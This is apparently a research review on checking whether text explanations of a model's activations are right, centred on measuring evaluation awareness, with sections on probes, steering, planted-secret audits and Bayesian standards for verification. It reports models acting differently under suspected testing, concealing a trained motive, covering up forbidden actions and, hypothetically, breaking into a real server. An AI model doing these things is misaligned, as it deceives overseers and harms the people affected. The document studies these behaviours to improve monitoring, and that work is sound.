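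### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may use its knowledge of the tampering in its predictions, and the owner wants the AI to report it. The owner can train the AI on questions whose answers people can check. But an AI that reports what it believes happened would answer those questions the same way as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

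Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. Suppose training does not favor some AIs over others that perform equally well, and the graders would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. Training may then produce an AI that imitates the graders, even if they made no mistakes during training.

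This theorem doesn't apply directly to natural language autoencoders, which train on reconstruction instead of graded answers, but the distinction between truth and honesty does. Researchers know which of their transcripts come from tests, but they want to know how likely the model thinks a test is, given what it has read. An explanation could correctly identify a test that the model had not noticed. The verbalizer could also act like the imitator, because its warm start taught it to write what Claude would expect a model to be thinking. When an activation suggests a staged scenario, the verbalizer might report suspicion because such a scenario ought to arouse it.

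### Counting explanations that mention a test

Since nobody can observe the model's estimate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a measure based on explanations rises and falls when the estimate should. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation for each. A grader model classified each explanation by whether it indicated awareness of a test, and one positive was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This agreement shows that the grader classifies explanations much as the researchers do, but it is no evidence that the explanations are right.

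Across seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, the measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

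The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. Rates slightly above 5% are therefore weak evidence, while 26% is much harder to attribute to noise.

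The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation has the same independent chance p of a positive grade, the chance of flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A rate of 26% corresponds to a p of about 0.6%. With 100 tokens instead of 50, the same p would give a rate of 45%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary and recommend the measure for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

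### Changing what the model should believe

The difference between tests and real use was one of three comparisons. In another, the researchers steered the model with vectors for the difference between a prompt saying it was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added these vectors at every layer, at a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward the testing prompt raised the measure and steering away lowered it, even on exams where the model never mentioned a test.

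They also reanalyzed transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, in which auditors had steered the model away from awareness of being tested on nine alignment tests. On six of the tests, the model showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily lowered both the measure and the model's open mentions of testing.

For the remaining comparison, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice exam question about an unknown compound became a casual message from a chemist who had just made the compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

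On the blackmail test, contrary to the general pattern, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This was also the only evaluation with open mentions in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a model voices its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will include none of them about 78% of the time. But sampling can't explain why the explanations of tokens right next to the open mentions also did not indicate awareness. The explanations often did not reflect suspicion even when the model's own words gave independent evidence of it, so an auditor should not conclude that a model suspected nothing just because no explanation indicates suspicion.

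### A state or a belief

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model differs between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is laid out like a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

The chemistry question illustrates the problem, since the rewrite removed both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test. Some explanations that counted as aware also read like descriptions of format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A model could recognize the style of a well-known exam without believing that anyone is testing it. The two flagged Claude Code conversations suggest that discussion of testing can also trigger the measure.

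Studies of probes have found this kind of confusion. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on activations from an open Llama model to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests. When another model rewrote real requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational test items as tests, so it had evidently learned to detect the format.

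Devbunova then trained a new probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, which suggests that activations contain information about more than format. But all the conversational test items came from a single collection of dialogues, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize that collection.

Steering vectors can have a similar problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 versions of an evaluation-awareness direction by changing only the wording that announced a test or real use. Directions from different wordings were typically about 68° apart, and whether larger models seemed more or less aware of testing depended on the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used vectors that came from a contrast between prompts, so the vectors may partly reflect phrasing.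 They also added the vectors at the layer the verbalizer reads, so explanations might mention a test simply because the added vector represents one.

Evidence from behavior is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama model along an evaluation direction. Steering toward "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, and steering toward "deployment" lowered it by a similar amount. Random vectors had no such effect, so the direction influences behavior.

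However, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points when 35 models were told that a grader would assess the response. If the direction represented a belief that someone is grading the model, steering toward it should have made the model more cautious. But a model might also become less cautious in a test because nothing in it is real, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The word "awareness" may cover several different things. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of it across their models and found a significant correlation for only one of the 15 pairs.

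News coverage can easily conflate a model's internal state with a belief. For example, Claude Mythos Preview set a misleading variable after using forbidden macros, and The Decoder described this as a deliberate attempt to deceive a suspected grader. The explanations alone cannot establish that the model had this intention.

### Narrowing the alternatives

A defender of the study can reply that several successful predictions together rule out many alternatives. A state that tracked only multiple-choice layout would not explain the results on the blackmail scenario, which has no such layout. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the results on the odds of belief against a rival account:

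odds after = odds before × P(results | belief) / P(results | rival)

The results are about as likely if the model has only a general sense of artificiality as if it holds the belief. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and more experiments of the same kind would not change this. If the results instead had an 80% chance under the belief explanation and a 10% chance under the other, they would raise the odds in favor of belief eightfold.

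The defender might also ask what more a belief would have to be. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one informal sign that an AI knows a fact is that a feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its performance by doing so. By that standard, a state might be close enough to a belief for an auditor's purposes if it guided the model's behavior and tracked tests themselves, in many different forms, and not just their usual appearance.

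Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying a prompt's appearance independently of the evidence it gives about its purpose. For example, a developer with a live outage might send a bug report laid out exactly like a SWE-bench problem. A natural-looking conversation might contain an indirect sign of staging, such as a company whose employees all have the same phone number. Real conversations about designing tests could control for the topic of testing. The table shows how high the measure should be in each case, depending on what it tracks.

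| Prompt | Belief in a test | Artificial appearance | Testing as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout, strong signs of real use | Low | High | Low |
| Natural style, indirect signs of staging | High | Low | Low |
| Real conversation about designing tests | Low | Low | High |

The researchers would need to vary the strength of the evidence, since a suspicious model might think the outage was staged too. They could then steer the model with edited explanations to see whether the state also affects its behavior.

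### Human self-reports

Psychologists have a similar problem with people's accounts of their own minds. As Šekrst and Geld recount, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When explaining a judgment, people may rely on general beliefs about how people make such judgments.

In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained a choice they had not made, using language much like that used to explain real choices. The experimenters could identify these mistakes only because they had a record of the original choice.

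Self-reports can still be useful. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of information that people attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference, such as why they made a decision. A later analysis of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to explain one's thinking changed performance. A verbalizer's output is not quite either kind of report, because the verbalizer is a separate model that did not take part in the task and interprets a stored activation afterwards.

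Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this separation could be an advantage. Training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what is in the activation, so it may report honestly even when the target model would lie. Šekrst and Geld reply that the people Nisbett and Wilson studied were also sincere but still wrong about the causes of their judgments.

One proposal sets two conditions for treating a report as evidence about its source: the state must cause the report, and the report must be about that state. The round trip meets the causal condition but leaves open what the state represents. For example, a state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, or it might represent large cities in the southern United States. A state that is active in benchmarks and staged scenarios is just as ambiguous. The verbalizer may label it "evaluation" partly because of the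 vocabulary it learned during the warm start.

### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can get around the lack of a record by planting the answer themselves. In the auditing game, explanations helped agents find a motive that a model had been trained to have and to conceal. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal something missing from a model's output. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a production model has no planted answer to check explanations against.

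The planted motive was also unusually easy to name, unlike a suspicion that arises in a single conversation. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and explanations sometimes mentioned the study directly.

The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had found a related feature in a layer just before the model's midpoint. The autoencoder that read that layer revealed the motive. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks of the model but not the motive connecting them. An auditor of a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

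Success at finding planted secrets doesn't guarantee success with other questions. Bazzani and Mossing made several changes to their autoencoder's design, and most of its scores improved substantially, including those for finding a secret word. But it got no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. Of their tests, this is the closest to a question about the model's reasons.

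A planted response to testing would be a closer match than a planted word. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it detects a test and found a direction whose removal suppresses that behavior. Researchers could vary the signs of a test in such a model's input and compare the explanations with a known change in behavior. But the model might have learned simpler cues than those that make an ordinary model suspicious, so a good result would not give auditors an error rate for production models.

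## How to argue that an explanation has been verified

Auditors of production models have no planted answers to check explanations against, but developers already rely on these explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anyone who acts on their output needs a way to argue that a particular explanation is right and say how strong the argument is.

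### From understanding networks to trusting explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that the mechanisms proved difficult to explain completely, but that translating internal activity into text was tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

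Disappointment with older tools was part of the reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

The need for internal monitoring was also growing. Developers have mostly looked for problems in a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

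An investigator in that position needs to know whether their explanation of one activation is right. Researchers still disagree about whether people can understand networks in principle, but that is a separate question.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives reasons for pessimism. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, studied networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed, and large language models have billions.

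Hilton suspects that confusion about what "full understanding" means has held the field back, and offers a measurable standard. Researchers explain a network by estimating its performance from its structure, without running it on examples. They then measure, in bits, how surprising the network's actual performance is given that estimate, and add the surprise of any results the estimate relied on. They fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the amount of optimization used to select it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits of optimization, so a full explanation of that network could leave at most 10 bits of surprise.

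Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project that labeled GPT-2's neurons, is much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that most neurons are readable with better tools. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In the 2023 project, only 1.7% of neurons had counted as interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but warns that the 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable.

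A correct label for part of a model doesn't establish what that part is doing on a particular occasion. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a news report in the Hindustan Times, describes a neuron in an image model that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata interprets it as a detector of pointed objects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what any neuron does. In the report's fanciful example, the same neuron might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

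### Why verification still needs mechanisms

Mechanisms still matter, because an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unrecovered, and some of that may be impossible to express in words. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The unrecovered share of the variance is not the share of facts that an explanation misses, and a fact that matters a great deal may account for almost none of it. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share p = 1% of its activations, and that the suspicion shifts an activation of length 1 by a distance δ = 0.3, independently of everything else. If the total variance is V = 0.50, as in the earlier worked example, the suspicion's share of it is

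p(1 − p)δ² / V = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.09 / 0.50 ≈ 0.0018

An autoencoder that never conveyed this suspicion would lose less than 0.002 of its FVE. It could leave the suspicion out whether its FVE was 0.7 or 0.99, so better reconstruction alone would not solve the problem.

A stronger argument for studying mechanisms is that good tests depend on knowing about them. Earlier work had shown Fraser-Taliente and colleagues which layer to read in both the rhyme experiment on Haiku 3.5 and the auditing game. Without that knowledge, an auditor who sees no effect can't easily tell whether the explanation is false or the test used the wrong layer.

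This argument supports finding out where and how a model handles one kind of information, which is much less than fully understanding the network. Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models think and generalize, so it has not abandoned this kind of knowledge. But if the field neglected such knowledge, auditors might have many explanations and few good ways to test them.

### Independence, reference and stakes

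Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will treat an explanation as testimony. After Anthropic's announcement, news outlets wrote that the method revealed models' actual thoughts. A regulator who believes this might take an explanation as a confession, or the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

Šekrst and Geld compare what a verbalizer writes with a person's statement that cilantro tastes like soap to them. Nobody else can check the statement, but listeners accept it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If the person adds that the taste made them leave a restaurant early, that is a claim about causes, which people often get wrong. Verbalizers have not yet been shown to be reliable on either kind of statement, so Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting what they write.

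To be *independent*, a check must have been able to refute the explanation, and the verbalizer must not have been able to adapt to it in training. Researchers showed in 2018 that some explanation methods produced the same output even after the model's weights were randomized, so that output could not have been about anything the model had learned. A natural language autoencoder would probably pass this minimal test, because its explanations vary with the activation. But an auditor needs the check to be independent for the claim at issue, and a score that hardly changes when the claim becomes false is unlikely to refute it.

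*Reference* means that the explanation must be about the state as well as caused by it. Šekrst and Geld use the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. Smoke means fire in the sense that fire causes it, which leaves no room for error, but a person who shouts "fire" is making a claim that may be false. The round trip shows that the activation helped cause the text, as fire causes smoke, but readers take the text as a claim about the activation.

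Their practical remedy is to print identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. The explanation of the warfarin question shows both the appeal of this and a difficulty:

| Text from the explanation | Field | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The user is asking about giving ibuprofen to their mother, who takes warfarin. | Identifying | The transcript |
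| The state represents a danger of bleeding. | Unclear | A probe or an intervention |
| The model is preparing a cautious answer because it suspects a safety test. | Characterizing | An intervention |

The middle sentence helps locate the activation, but it is also a claim about what the state represents. Three separate fields for claims about the input, the state and the processing would avoid this ambiguity.

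Separate fields could also make identifying clauses look better supported than they are, because the reconstruction score supports them only as a group. Dingeto found that changing a single specific claim rarely changed the score noticeably, so "mother" would be in the field that seems safer even though it is wrong.

The *stakes* condition requires stronger evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. Šekrst and Geld therefore demand intervention tests in audits but not in exploratory work, where a reported error rate and separate fields may be enough. They want developers to publish the rate of false claims among those people can check, and to treat it as a lower bound on the error rate among claims people can't check. This is a sensible default, but the rate isn't a true lower bound, because verbalizers don't necessarily get claims about processing wrong more often just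 because those claims are harder to check.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Šekrst and Geld object that the usual advice to check explanations by other methods is least useful for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where there is no ground truth for a production model. They are right about the ground truth, but they may underestimate intervention. Researchers can steer a production model and observe its behavior without knowing its objectives, and the result can still be evidence against an explanation.

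### What a claim of verification should state

Suppose that during a security exercise, an AI agent breaks into a server that turns out to belong to a real company. An explanation of the model's activation just before the break-in includes the sentence "The model takes the server for part of a simulation." If this is right, the developer should improve how the model judges its surroundings. If it is wrong, the model may have been willing to attack a real company, a more serious problem.

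A report that "researchers verified the explanation" would be nearly useless here because it doesn't identify which claim they checked. They could have checked that the instructions described a simulation, that the activation represents the server as simulated, or that the model broke in because it represented the server that way. The transcript can settle only the first. A report should therefore quote the exact claim and state whether it is about the instructions, the activation, or the cause of the model's behavior.

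It should then describe the test and the result that would have counted against the claim. The investigators might edit the explanation to say that the server belongs to a real company, then steer the model with the difference. If the model broke in because it took the server for a simulation, it should now break in less often. They should write down this prediction before running the test, since almost any change in behavior can look like confirmation afterwards.

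The choice of rival explanations determines what a successful test shows. Denamganaï recommends rivals that are as specific as the explanation being tested. "The model is processing text about a server" is a poor rival because it is true whether or not the explanation is. A better one is "The model takes the server for a real one and considers the break-in permitted." If this rival is true, the edit should change little, because the model already has the information.

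A third possibility is that the model had no view about the server and was just following its instructions. The edit might then still stop the break-in by acting as a new instruction, so the test would not rule this possibility out. The report should list the rival explanations that the test leaves open as well as those it rules out, and include what a careful reader could conclude from the transcript alone. If the instructions repeatedly described the exercise as a simulation, the explanation may only restate them.

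Readers also need to know how often the test gives the wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported each of their case studies with other methods, but a few published successes aren't enough to estimate an error rate. That requires a count of every claim tested, including the failures, preferably for claims of the same kind about the same model and layer.

A short report on the invented incident could meet these requirements:

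The claim, which concerns the model's processing, is that the model broke in because it took the server for a simulation. If so, steering it toward "the server is real" should reduce break-ins. There were 9 break-ins in 50 runs with this steering, against 41 in 50 with control vectors. This result rules out the explanation that the model knew the server was real and thought the break-in was permitted. It does not rule out the explanation that the model had no view on whether the server was real and treated the edit as an instruction. The transcript alone is inconclusive. In 40 trials on models with planted answers, the test passed 18 of 20 true claims and 4 of 20 false ones. If the developer accepts the claim and it is false, they might overlook a willingness to attack real companies.

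The error rate was measured on planted cases, so it may not hold for the model under investigation. Readers can see this limitation and give the result less weight.

### An illustration in odds

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change an investigator's mind. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds in favor of a claim by its likelihood ratio (the "multiplier" in the table below). The numbers in this example are illustrative.

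The investigators start with even odds that the claim is true. Suppose the explanation has a high reconstruction score, but true and false versions of the claim would reach that score equally often. The investigators then have the reconstructor choose between the claim and a matched rival, and it chooses the claim. Suppose its choices in this test are correct 60% of the time, close to the 60.2% Denamganaï measured for claims about the input. Finally, the claim passes the steering test, which has the error rates given in the sample report.

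| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| High reconstruction score | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Reconstructor prefers the claim | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Claim passes the steering test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

The steering test provides most of the evidence because false claims usually fail it. If the claim had failed the test, the multiplier for the odds would have been 10%/80%, or one-eighth, and the probability would have dropped from 60% to about 16%. The reconstruction score can't raise or lower the odds.

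The 87% is sensitive to the error rates. Four false passes in 20 trials are compatible with a false-pass rate of up to about 44%. At that rate, the steering test would multiply the odds by only about 2, and the final probability would be about 75%.

Multiplying is also valid only if the tests' errors are independent. The forced choice and the steering vector both came from the same reconstructor, so an error in how it processes a word could distort both results. Repeating the forced choice doesn't help much, because ten runs of the same comparison may repeat the same error.

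The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose 70% of a verbalizer's checkable claims are false, and investigators assume, as Šekrst and Geld do, that the claims that can't be checked are false at least as often. They should then start with odds no higher than 3 to 7 that such a claim is true. The same evidence raises those odds to about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. The starting odds are much lower for a monitor that screens ordinary traffic. If only one flagged claim in 100 were true before testing, the evidence would raise its probability to about 6%, leaving nearly 15 false alarms for every real case.

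The stakes determine how high the odds need to be. If acting on a false claim would cost W, and failing to act on a true one would cost M, acting is worthwhile when

odds > W / M

Even odds would easily justify an extra hour of investigation, because little is lost if the explanation is wrong. But suppose that wrongly telling the public that the model was confused would be 20 times as harmful as wrongly withholding that account. Publishing it would then require odds of more than 20 to 1. Odds of 6.75 to 1 would not be enough, but a further independent test with the same error rates would raise them to about 30 to 1.

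### Mistakes on both sides

Fluent writing can mislead a tool's supporters. The style penalty keeps true and false explanations equally fluent, so fluency barely changes the odds that an explanation is true. A high average score is better evidence, but it applies to explanations in general and can't support a single sentence about a motive.

An explanation that doesn't mention a suspicion can also mislead readers. Suppose that explanations mention a suspicion in 30% of transcripts where the model has one, and in 4% of those where it doesn't. A mention would multiply the odds that the model has a suspicion by 7.5, but the absence of one would multiply them by 70%/96%, or about 0.73. If the probability was 50% beforehand, the absence of a mention would lower it only to 42%, which is far too high to rule out a suspicion.

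Usefulness and unsupported details can increase together, as they did for Lek and colleagues, so critics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a tool because some details are false. In Bazzani and Mossing's example, the explanation of the Korean-language event had the wrong universities but the right theme. Suppose a verbalizer describes such an event for 60% of texts that are about one and 1% of texts that aren't. The description then multiplies the odds of that theme by 60, even if every name in it is wrong. If the theme's probability was 1% before, it rises to about 38%, which makes the theme well worth checking.

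Treating an unverified claim as refuted is also a mistake. Without a relevant test, the claim is as likely to be true as it was before. An auditor should keep it out of the findings but may still have good reason to investigate it, particularly if it concerns a motive that would be dangerous to miss.
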